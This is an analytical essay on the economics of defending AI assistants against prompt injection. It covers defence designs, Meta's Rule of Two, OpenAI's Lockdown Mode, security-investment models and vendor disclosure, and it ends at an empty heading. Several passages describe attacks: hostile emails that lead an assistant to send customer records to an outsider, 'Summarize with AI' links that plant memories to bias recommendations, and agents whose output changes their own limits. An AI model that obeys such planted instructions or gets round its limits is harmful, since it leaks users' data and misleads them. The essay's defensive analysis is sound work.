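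AgentDyn is a severe test for designs like CaMeL because Li and colleagues filled it with the tasks that such designs handle worst. They were not trying to discredit rivals, since Li had also led the work on PIGuard and DRIFT. A business whose tasks are mostly predictable would see a much smaller drop in finished tasks. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced the share of tasks finished by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most with four of the five models.

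These designs held up better than guardrails against adaptive attackers, because rewording an attack does not change which actions the software allows. For every type of task, at most 11% of Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, a similar design by some of the same researchers. However, Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly tested this class of defence against fixed attacks, as they had once tested guardrails. In their own test of Progent, with a small open model as the agent, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote by hand to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They regard this as one small data point, and nobody has yet tested these designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues' tests did for other defences.

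### The rule of two

Few application vendors will rebuild a product around CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline for designers, which borrows its name from a security policy for the Chromium web browser. Meta lists three properties that make an agent dangerous in combination:

- It processes text that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
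- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in any one session: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating externally. A broker's assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches customer records and sends replies has all three. The broker could restrict it to emails from trusted senders, cut it off from the records, or have staff approve what it sends. Each option removes a step that a hostile email needs to steal data, but also removes something the broker paid for.

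Meta gives worked examples but no measurements of the cost. Its imaginary travel assistant asks the user before paying a deposit. Its research assistant can visit any website but has no access to private accounts, and its coding agent works on internal systems but sees only material from approved authors. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a job, so it might gather information from the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

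Following the rule does not make an agent safe. Besides the risk of careless approvals, Meta acknowledges that an agent with two of the properties can still give a wrong answer because of something an attacker wrote. Meta also expects that the rule will not suit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security called the rule helpful but said that researchers had already made attacks work with only two of the properties.

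### Why specialists expect no complete fix

Fogel, an OWASP contributor, described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem because a language model cannot reliably give one part of its input authority over another. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre made much the same argument. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

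Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with older security flaws in which data and commands share a channel. Telephone networks once sent control signals along the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could imitate the signals. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Developers likewise fixed SQL injection by separating commands from data, not by getting better at recognising malicious queries. Narisetty and colleagues cite research which found that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably creates this separation inside a language model.

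According to the news site The Record, David C prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that people without its authority can trick into using that authority for them. The usual remedies for confused deputies do not work on language models.

The situation is not hopeless, for two reasons. First, CaMeL comes close to a fix for tasks that someone can plan in advance, because it puts the missing boundary outside the model. Second, models are improving, and several imperfect protections together may be enough for many purposes. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it, with all its filters running, and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Without filters, the same model had resisted in only 1 of 100 scenarios against a stronger attacker with far more attempts. The two tests differ too much to show how much the filters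 contributed, but they do show that incomplete protection can still stop many attacks.

Ordinary controls can also fail in unexpected ways when the user is an agent. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed. In other attacks, the agent's own output changed the limits meant to contain it. Rescorla concludes that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely.

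### Protections that the customer has to switch on

A vendor that applies strict limits to everyone takes features away from all its customers, most of whom will never face a serious attacker. This is a good reason to make the limits optional. Even researchers face pressure to avoid interruptions. Li and colleagues' agents failed tasks because they kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the team instructed them to carry on without asking. This made the test easier to run but removed one of the main protections a real product would have.

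OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a setting in ChatGPT, is a well-documented commercial example. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February 2026. The setting mainly limits the third property on Meta's list, communication with the outside world. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, so an attacker who has hijacked a conversation cannot make it send data out by requesting a live page. The user also loses:

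- images from the web in ordinary replies
- Deep Research, which compiles long reports from online sources
- Agent Mode, which carries out tasks for the user
- file downloads for data analysis
- network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, hidden instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach ChatGPT and make its answer wrong with this setting on. It reduces the risk that private data will leak but does not eliminate it. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

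At first only organisations on the enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' versions of ChatGPT could use the setting, and an administrator had to create a special role and assign people to it. OpenAI extended the setting to personal and small business accounts in June. These users have to turn it on in the security settings, and they can turn it off again for a single conversation.

OpenAI says the mode is for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and "is not necessary for most users". That is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals. All users get some protections by default, including monitoring and measures against leaking data through web addresses. The claim is less convincing for an employee of a small broker who connects ChatGPT to a mailbox full of customer records. The broker is not prominent, but its customers have a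 lot to lose, and someone there would need to have heard of prompt injection to look for the setting.

OpenAI also labels some features that connect to the network "Elevated Risk" so that users can decide for themselves whether to use them. It says it will remove a label once its safeguards are good enough, and that the industry has not yet fully dealt with the risks of these features. A label doesn't reduce functionality, and it gives users information that OpenAI already has. But it leaves the decision to users, and other people would bear some of the losses from a bad one.

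### What more spending would not buy

Even with an unlimited budget, the insurance broker could not buy an assistant in 2026 that answers strangers from the customer database without supervision and that no stranger can hijack. The broker could choose an assistant built on a more resistant model, add a guardrail, and have staff approve every message before it goes out. Each of these would make a theft less likely, but would also cost money, block some legitimate emails or take up staff time. The broker could also keep the assistant out of the customer database whenever it handles a stranger's email, and have staff look up the answers.

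A law that made the vendor or the broker pay for every loss would not produce such an assistant either, but it would give them a reason to use existing protections or settle for a less capable product. Over some years, it might also lead them to fund research that gives them better options. In the meantime, some attacks will succeed against firms that have spent as much on security as anyone could reasonably ask.

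Under-provision should therefore be measured against the protections a firm could have had, some of which are cheap, rather than against perfect security. The broker could allow its assistant to write only to addresses already in its customer files, and have staff approve messages to any others. That would have stopped the assistant from sending 10,000 records to an outside address in response to the attacker's email, though staff would have had some extra work on enquiries from new customers. If the broker has not done this, technical limits do not explain why.

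## How much security would a profit-seeking firm buy?

Suppose the insurance broker's managers understand prompt injection, know what each defence costs, and care only about profit. They would still leave out some protections, because past a certain point another dollar spent on security prevents less than a dollar of losses. The standard tool for finding that point is the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which predates AI assistants but applies to anything a thief might want.

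### The Gordon-Loeb model

A firm has something to protect, such as a customer database, and decides once how much to spend on protecting it for a period, say a year. If it spends nothing extra, a breach happens with probability v and costs the firm L. If it spends z, the probability falls to S(z, v). The benefit of spending is the reduction in expected loss, and the cost is z, so the firm chooses z to maximise

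$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

In the original paper, v is the chance that an attack succeeds once someone launches it, and L already includes the chance of an attack. The simpler definitions used here come from a later summary, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016).

Gordon and Loeb made three assumptions about S. Information that nobody could steal anyway stays safe whatever the firm spends. A firm that spends nothing stays at v. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before, and no amount of money lowers it to zero. The firm should then keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

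$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1$$

Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000. That is reasonable for a loss the firm can absorb. They excluded catastrophic losses and noted that a firm that dislikes risk would spend more.

### The broker's budget

One of the simplest formulas that meets these conditions is

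$$S(z,v) = \frac{v}{1 + az}$$

where a measures how well the money works. Let a be 0.00001 per dollar, so that spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach and spending $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. Putting this formula into the rule for the last dollar gives

$$\frac{avL}{(1+az)^2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z^* = \frac{\sqrt{avL} - 1}{a}$$

If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of losses, and the firm should spend nothing.

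Suppose the broker has a 20% chance each year of having its customer records stolen through the assistant, and that a theft would cost the firm $2 million in investigation, notification and lost business. Then avL is 0.00001 × 0.2 × 2,000,000 = 4. Its square root is 2, so the best amount to spend is (2 − 1) / 0.00001 = $100,000. This lowers the chance of a theft to 10% and the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000, so the firm is $100,000 better off after paying for the protection.

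The theft would also cost the 10,000 customers $600 each, or $6 million in total. Counting their losses raises L to $8 million and avL to 16. The square root is 4, and the best spending for the firm and its customers combined is $300,000. The table also shows the results if the initial chance of a theft is 5%.

| Chance of theft with no extra spending | Losses counted | avL | Best spending | Chance of theft afterwards |
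|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The broker's ($2 million) | 4 | $100,000 | 10% |
| 20% | Everyone's ($8 million) | 16 | $300,000 | 5% |
| 5% | The broker's ($2 million) | 1 | $0 | 5% |
| 5% | Everyone's ($8 million) | 4 | $100,000 | 2.5% |

At a 20% risk, the broker spends $100,000 on security and leaves $800,000 in expected losses, for a total cost to everyone of $900,000. Spending $300,000 would reduce that total to $700,000. The extra $200,000 would lower customers' expected losses by $300,000 but the broker's own by only $100,000, leaving the broker as badly off as if it had spent nothing. This is the rational underinvestment that the Council of Economic Advisers described.

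The customers lose three times as much as the broker, so including their losses quadruples the total, but the best spending only triples, from $100,000 to $300,000. At a 5% risk the gap matters more in one respect, because the broker buys no security.

Spending is also a poor measure of security. If halving the risk took $10,000, the broker in the first row would spend about $53,000, roughly half as much as before, and its chance of a theft would fall to about 3%. If it took $400,000, the broker would spend nothing.

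### The 37% rule

In the first row, the broker spends 25% of its expected loss of $400,000, the highest share this formula for S ever gives. Gordon and Loeb also examined a more general version, with the denominator raised to a power, and a second family of formulas. In both, the optimal spending never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection, and it was usually much less.

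They left open whether the limit held more widely. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever S is log-convex in z, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The proof is short. The logarithm of S then lies above any straight line that touches it. Draw the line that touches it at the best spending z*, where the remaining probability is S*. The rule for the last dollar fixes the slope of that line at −1/(LS*), so at zero spending

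$$\ln v \;\ge\; \ln S^* + \frac{z^*}{L S^*}$$

Writing u for z*/(LS*) and rearranging gives

$$\frac{z^*}{vL} \;\le\; u\,e^{-u} \;\le\; \frac{1}{e}$$

because the expression in the middle is largest when u is 1.

Lelarge also gave a reason to expect this shape. Suppose a firm can choose from a list of independent protections, each letting through a certain fraction of attacks, and buys the best value first. The fractions multiply, and each dollar removes a smaller percentage of the risk as the firm works down the list.

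But the limit can fail when a protection removes a threat altogether. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that can eliminate a risk by spending a fixed sum. If $390,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $400,000, and half the money would remove about half the risk, the firm should spend nearly the whole $390,000. Willemson showed that the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's exact conditions, and nearly 100% without a technical requirement about the smoothness of S. Hausken had already found counterexamples using curves on which the first dollars achieve little. For the broker, cutting the assistant off from the customer database is a protection of Willemson's kind, and the fixed sum is the value of the work the assistant can no longer do.

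The rule therefore does not always hold, and Willemson pointed out that nobody has shown that any of these formulas describes a real firm's risk. It is still a useful reminder that a firm may be spending the right amount on security while spending far less than it expects to lose. Even the spending that is best for everyone, in the second row of the table, is only 19% of everyone's expected loss.

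The second family of formulas has the odder consequence that a firm should spend nothing on protecting a system so exposed that a given sum would hardly reduce the risk. With the same value of a and a potential loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculated that a firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. An assistant that obeys most of the hostile emails it reads might fall into the upper range. But in the model a firm can only protect the system or leave it exposed, while the broker could also give the assistant less to do.

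### Attackers who respond

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker does not react to what the firm does. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who pays for each attempt, gains from a success, and keeps trying as long as doing so is profitable. The firm can then try to make its system so hard to breach that the attacker does not start.

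In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach costs the firm 10 units and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and has a 75% chance of success if the firm spends nothing on security. The firm's best choice is to spend 6.88 units, just enough to deter the attacker. Gordon and Loeb's formula, which assumes a single attempt, gives 1.74 units. Ebel and Mitra found that the best level of spending is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure and can jump abruptly when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly.

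Spending can also drop suddenly to zero. If each attempt cost the attacker half as much in the same example, deterrence would cost the firm about 14 units, more than the breach itself, and the firm would do best to spend nothing. This matters for AI products because automation is making attempts cheaper, as the tests of Google's Gemini models showed. Cheaper attacks might lead firms to spend more, but some might rationally give up on deterrence. The example leaves out the possibility that the firm notices the repeated attempts and blocks the sender, which would make deterrence cheaper.

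### How often do attackers try?

The broker's 20% is invented, and no published figure could replace it. A real estimate would require knowing how many hostile inputs reach assistants like the broker's and what share of them succeed. Researchers have measured success rates in simulations, but the conditions rarely match those of a real product. Evidence on the number of hostile inputs consists mostly of scattered reports.

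In one of the best-documented cases, Microsoft (2026) security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts designed to plant something in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in industries including finance, health and law. Typically, a website offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If this worked, the assistant might recommend that company weeks later without the user knowing why.

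All 31 were real businesses, including one security vendor. They needed no expertise, because free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a website cited in AI answers. These attackers were presumably marketing departments, whereas those in most academic papers are specialists with plenty of computing power.

The finding is weaker evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Microsoft did not report how many links it had examined or how many people clicked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The prompts were also written to bias advice, not to steal records. The study shows that many people will try to manipulate assistants when it is easy and profitable, but it is not enough to estimate v.

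The phishing emails that Barracuda found show that criminals are trying to attack AI assistants too, but few incidents have been recorded. Attackers may still find older methods easier. Incidents may also go undetected, since the victim of a biased recommendation sees no sign of it, and a firm that keeps no logs may never connect a leak with its assistant.

### What does a breach cost?

Estimates of L vary widely. Ebel and Mitra cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.24 million in 2021. Gordon and Loeb cite an older American survey, run with the FBI's participation, in which organisations that estimated their losses put them at over $2 million on average. But in the UK government's breaches survey, 95% of businesses' most disruptive incidents cost £4,000 or less.

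These figures differ because they count different things. IBM's is an average for data breaches, which a few very large losses can raise. The British figure covers every kind of incident that a business noticed, including harmless phishing emails. In the model, a broker that took £4,000 as its potential loss would spend nothing, whatever the probability. One that took IBM's average, with the same 20% chance, would spend about $191,000. The right figure for a theft of 10,000 customer records is probably closer to IBM's, but such a theft is much less likely than a phishing email.

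Gordon and Loeb warned that security vendors naturally emphasise the huge potential loss, although the expected loss is typically ten times smaller. Managers can also easily underestimate the loss. One who has seen ten harmless phishing emails may conclude that attacks cost nothing, although nearly all of the expected loss comes from attacks that succeed.

### The case for spending little

The most thorough defence of low spending concerns robust models. Raff and colleagues measure a firm's exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and argue that for most firms the probability is too low to justify a robust model, which is expensive to train and less accurate.

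Part of the argument is that attackers choose the easiest route. An attacker with full knowledge of a hospital's diagnostic model could alter a scan so that the model misses a cancer, but anyone with enough access to do that undetected could change the patient's record instead. Virus writers do not need machine learning to get past a scanner because they have standard tools for disguising their files. Attacks also work much less well without inside knowledge of the model. In one evaluation that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks that succeeded every time with full knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge.

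They sorted attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows, and estimated the probabilities using their own judgment. They rated data poisoning unrealistic or impractical for the average company. They thought ordinary privacy techniques could deal with attempts to extract training data, and that copying a model was seldom worth the trouble. They counted only altered inputs from attackers with partial or little knowledge as a realistic threat that might call for a robust model.

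Raff and colleagues then looked for real attacks, mainly in a public collection kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, and ended up with eight cases. Three were academic demonstrations. In another three, an outsider found a weakness and reported or published it, and there was no evidence that a criminal had used it. In the seventh, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. In the only case that was plainly a crime for profit, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that the office should have used something other than faces, such as fingerprints or a cryptographic key issued in person.

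That is their general advice. Before paying for a robust model, a firm should use ordinary controls:

- require a credit card or a registered key before anyone can query the model
- add hand-written rules that an attacker cannot easily satisfy
- retrain regularly, so that an attack that works this quarter may fail in the next
- have people check a random sample of the model's decisions

The last of these also helps estimate the missing probability. If checkers look at a few thousand decisions and find no sign of manipulation, attacks that a person can recognise must be rare.

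A survey of 271 people who build AI systems supports part of this argument. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked them what an outsider could see or change. Academic papers often assume that attackers can alter a large share of the training data or send a model huge numbers of queries. In practice, companies often restricted this access, and many either let outsiders query the model freely or did not let them query it at all. Still, all six types of attack in the survey were possible in some of the companies, and some versions need little data or few queries.

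A firm can also have a reason to delay spending on security. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods and finds that an expected change in technology can lower optimal spending today. A broker that expects next year's assistant to resist prompt injection better might reasonably put off an expensive defence for this year's, provided it can tolerate the risk in the meantime.

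### Does the argument cover agents?

Neither study looked specifically at agents like the broker's assistant. None of Raff and colleagues' eight cases involves a system that reads strangers' text and acts on it. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and their six attacks do not include prompt injection.

Some of the premises fail for such an agent. The attacker needs only an email address, not knowledge of the model's internals or access to its training data. The attacker can also practise on a copy of the product. Raff and colleagues concede that this mattered for Cylance, an antivirus program that anyone could buy and study. Researchers found a list inside it that they could use to make malicious files look harmless, and robust machine learning was one of the only workable remedies.

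The argument that attackers have easier routes is stronger, since a criminal can still phone a member of staff and ask for a password. But an attack through an assistant that reads everyone's email skips the step most phishing depends on, fooling a person, so the broker's staff training does nothing to stop it.

Later evidence strongly supports Raff and colleagues' advice to start with ordinary controls, since the defences that best withstood adaptive attacks were limits on what an agent may do. The choice of defence can also make a large difference to the broker's costs. Suppose the assistant handles a million emails a year, or 20 per employee per working day, and each legitimate email a guardrail blocks costs $10 of staff time. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of emails would then cost $100,000 a year, whether or not anyone attacks.

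If it also halved a 20% chance of theft, it would save the broker $200,000 in expected losses and be worth buying. The broker would break even if it blocked 2% of emails. If the customers' losses were also counted, it would be worth buying as long as it blocked no more than 8%. A guardrail that did nearly as much damage as PIGuard or ProtectAI did in Ma and colleagues' tests, which used text with more instructions than ordinary mail, would be a waste of money even with the customers' losses counted.

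By comparison, the rule would let the assistant write only to addresses already in the customer files unless a person approves. If 20 messages a day need approval and each takes a minute, staff would spend about 83 hours a year on approvals, which costs $3,300 at $40 an hour. If the rule stops only half of the thefts, because attackers find ways round it and staff sometimes approve without reading, it saves the broker $200,000 a year at a 20% risk of theft and $50,000 at 5%. Counting only the broker's own losses, the rule saves more than it costs as long as the chance of a theft is above about one in 300.

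This seems to conflict with the third row of the table, where the broker sensibly spends nothing at a 5% risk. The difference arises because the formula for S assumes that halving the risk always costs $100,000. Gordon and Loeb suggest treating z as spending beyond the measures a firm already has. On that reading, the broker adopts the cheap rules first and only then decides whether to spend another $100,000. At a 5% risk, the broker could still decide not to.

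So the argument justifies forgoing expensive protection much better than it justifies having none. It also applies more to the broker than to its supplier. Raff and colleagues list three kinds of organisation that should take robustness seriously: those that offer attackers a large reward, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models many customers build on. A 200-person broker is arguably none of these, but the model provider certainly belongs to the third group, and a successful application vendor may too. Raff and colleagues also expect the risk to grow for everyone, because manipulating the model will eventually become the easiest way in as firms improve their ordinary security. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

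Limits on actions do little against the kind of manipulation Microsoft found, because an assistant that recommends the wrong supplier has sent no data and broken no rule about permissions. The broker could cheaply clear the assistant's memory regularly or block links that arrive with a request filled in. The managers would struggle to know whether either was worth doing, because they would first have to notice that the advice had changed.

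## Why is it hard to tell a secure AI product from an insecure one?

The broker's managers would have similar trouble before they bought an assistant. Every vendor would call its product secure, and a sales demonstration would show how well the assistant summarises ordinary mail, but not what it does with a hostile email. A well-known economic theory, first developed with used cars as the example, describes what happens when buyers cannot see quality.

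### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, tried to explain why a nearly new car sells for much less than a new one. Owners learn over time whether their car is good or a "lemon" (a bad one), but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars cannot get what their cars are worth and tend to keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

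Something similar could happen to AI assistants. Suppose half the vendors sell an assistant that resists attacks well, half sell one that resists them poorly, and the broker cannot tell them apart.

| Per employee per month | Resistant assistant | Weak assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the broker | $60 | $30 |
| Cost to the vendor | $48 | $25 |
| Value created by a sale | $12 | $5 |

The broker will pay no more than the average value, $45. Vendors of the resistant assistant would lose $3 per employee at that price, so they withdraw it. Buyers then realise that only weak assistants are left and pay no more than $30. For a firm with 200 staff, the broker and its vendor together are $16,800 a year worse off than if the broker could recognise the resistant product, not counting the losses of the broker's customers.

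If the broker believed that at least 60% of assistants were resistant, it would pay $48, and the resistant assistant could stay on the market. But its vendors would only break even, while vendors of the weak assistant would make $23 per employee, so a company deciding what to build next would build a weak one. Akerlof's explanation was that a seller who provides good quality raises the average for all sellers, so the returns go mainly to the group and not to that seller.

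In the worst case, there is no trade. Akerlof imagined cars whose quality was spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers who valued every car 50% more than its owner did. At a price p, only owners of cars with a quality below p will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody buys a car.

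Businesses still buy AI assistants because they can see most of what they are paying for, such as how well an assistant writes. For these products, the theory suggests only that vendors will compete on the qualities buyers can see and economise on security.

### Does the theory fit AI products?

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used Akerlof's theory in *Why Information Security is Hard* to explain why bad security products drive out good ones even when sellers compete. In his example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons are worth $1,000 each. The price starts at $2,000 and falls to $1,000, by which time no good cars are on sale.

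The theory assumes that sellers know more than buyers. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a Financial Cryptography blog post replying to Anderson, argues that sellers of security know as little as their customers, and calls the result a market for silver bullets. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

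Both descriptions fit parts of the AI industry. A model provider can run thousands of attacks on its own model and will know much more than the broker, but an application vendor may not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the makers of 30 prominent agents disclose. It notes that a company selling tools for building business agents cannot foresee every use, while its customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

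Akerlof found that trade continues if both sides are equally uninformed, because owners of good cars then have no reason to keep them off the market. Equal ignorance would keep the resistant assistant on the market, but it would not encourage anyone to improve it. A vendor that cannot measure robustness cannot tell whether its spending worked, and cannot charge more for any improvement.

Reputation is a better reason for optimism. Akerlof listed brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, since disappointed customers can stop buying. Most AI products are subscriptions, so customers can leave quickly, and a famous company has a lot to lose. The British businesses that worried little about software security because they bought from established companies had some reason to trust them. But according to Anderson, managers often buy big-name products they know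 to be worse because they are less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

Reputation protects buyers only if they hear about failures. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants about which providers they trusted most. Anthropic's Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users and 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. ChatGPT's rating was also 24 points higher among its users than among non-users. People may learn to trust an assistant by using it, or they may use the one they already trust. Either way, they learn from ordinary use how good its answers are, but very little about how it handles a hostile email.

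A larger buyer, such as a bank, can hire specialists to attack a product before it signs the contract. If the vendor then fixes the product for everyone, the broker benefits without paying. The broker gains less when the protection consists of settings, because the bank will configure only its own copy. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents generally offered guardrails as optional modules.

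### What a test can show

Suppose the broker does hire a specialist, who tries 300 known attacks on an assistant, and all of them fail. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts), the broker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. But a 1% success rate would still give an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers who adapt to a defence write different ones, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had seemed nearly perfect.

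Letting the specialist keep trying until an attack works is not much better, because almost every product fails eventually. Measuring how much effort an attack takes is more useful. Kurakin and colleagues did this by giving attackers the same number of attempts against each model, and found that models do differ in how well they resist attack. But few buyers could pay for such a test.

The test results also go out of date. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT models, Claude or Google's Gemini, so one provider's update can change many products at once. Nine of the agents let customers choose models from different providers, and HubSpot's agent builder picks the model automatically. A new model may well be more robust than the old one, but the broker would have to repeat the test to find out.

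Buyers may not discover that an AI product is insecure even after using it. *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, a blog post by Schulhoff, who organised a large prompt injection competition, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to forward certain emails to a chief of staff. A hijacked assistant may send them to both the attacker and the chief of staff, so that nothing seems to have gone wrong. Someone who buys a bad used car, by contrast, finds out when it breaks down. Security is often what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it.

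Public incident records are little help in choosing between two AI assistants. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These totals include unintended outputs and operational failures as well as misuse, and they rise as more people use AI.

### What vendors publish

A vendor whose product resists attacks could publish evidence of that. In theory, if sellers can prove their quality cheaply, all but the worst will eventually do so. The best seller publishes first, buyers assume that the others are worse, and the next best then publishes to avoid being taken for one of the worst, and so on through the market.

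The makers of AI agents are a long way from that. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety, evaluation and impact topics for each agent, and found none for 135 of the 240 agent-topic pairs.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants that can use tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents that operate a web browser or device | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
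| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The makers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and no information was available about outside testing for 23. Seven agents had documented defences against prompt injection, and nine had no documented guardrails. Nine makers published capability scores for their agents, but often no safety results for the same agents.

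These counts measure openness rather than security. Staufer and colleagues used public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents. They sent their findings to the companies for correction, but only four made substantive comments. A company may have good defences that it does not describe publicly, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or because large customers can ask in private.

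Reported problems can make a product look less secure than it is. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, including Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with public information on all eight topics. A broker that avoided every agent with a reported problem would have ruled out the best-documented one. Popular products attract more researchers looking for flaws, so a product with no reported problems may only have been examined by fewer people.

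Business customers do receive some assurance, but most of it concerns compliance standards such as SOC 2, a common audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standards. An agent can obey hidden instructions in an email even if its maker has passed such an audit. HubSpot went further and named a firm that had tested its agent product by trying to break into it, but did not publish the methods or results.

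*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that train large models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the companies disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 2023's 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, which Wan and colleagues attributed to companies wanting to avoid a low score but having little reason to aim for a high one.

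The fall since 2024 is partly a result of stricter questions. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the amount of computing it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warned readers that the score measures disclosure, not model quality.

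The overall score is an especially poor guide to security because most of the questions are about other topics, such as training data and energy use. Only a few cover defences against attack, including whether a company gives developers built-in or recommended protections and whether it publishes evidence that its own protections work.

The two indexes' findings seem to conflict on whether companies that sell to businesses disclose more. The three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' index all sell mainly to businesses, which might mean that professional buyers demand more information. Yet Staufer and colleagues found the least information about business agents. The two indexes cover mostly different companies and use different questions. One company that declined to take part in Wan and colleagues' study said that this type of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

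### Claims about guardrails

A worried buyer can pay for extra protection, but its quality is also hard to judge. Schulhoff describes a typical sale, in an account that Schulhoff admits is somewhat speculative. A security company runs an automated attack tool against a customer's chatbot and gets it to produce hate speech. The customer's alarmed security chief then buys a guardrail that the seller says catches almost all attacks.

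Schulhoff objects that when a seller breaks a customer's model with an automated tool, this shows nothing specific to that customer, because such tools succeed against practically every model. The seller's figure for how well its guardrail works usually comes from a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models. Schulhoff also reports that several people in the industry privately doubted the products. They complained of misleading tests and of tests only in English, although attackers can translate a prompt.

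Tests with adaptive attackers support the point about fixed prompts. Schulhoff sells training courses and security advice, which is a reason for caution. But Schulhoff also says that resistance to attack is not a concern in 99% of deployments, which is unlikely to help sales of either. The post goes too far in claiming that guardrails do not deter attackers at all. The evidence comes from competitions whose entrants had signed up to break the guardrails, and a spammer with many other targets may give up sooner.

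Guardrail companies can therefore fairly reply that their products stop many ordinary attacks, as they did in Ma and colleagues' tests with a limited attacker. That justifies selling guardrails, but not claiming that they stop 99% of attacks. Exaggerated claims may not be dishonest, because a company that tests its guardrail only on fixed prompts may believe its own figure, as the silver bullets argument would predict. Others in the industry, such as Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, are frank about the limits of guardrails.

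### The IntelliVision case

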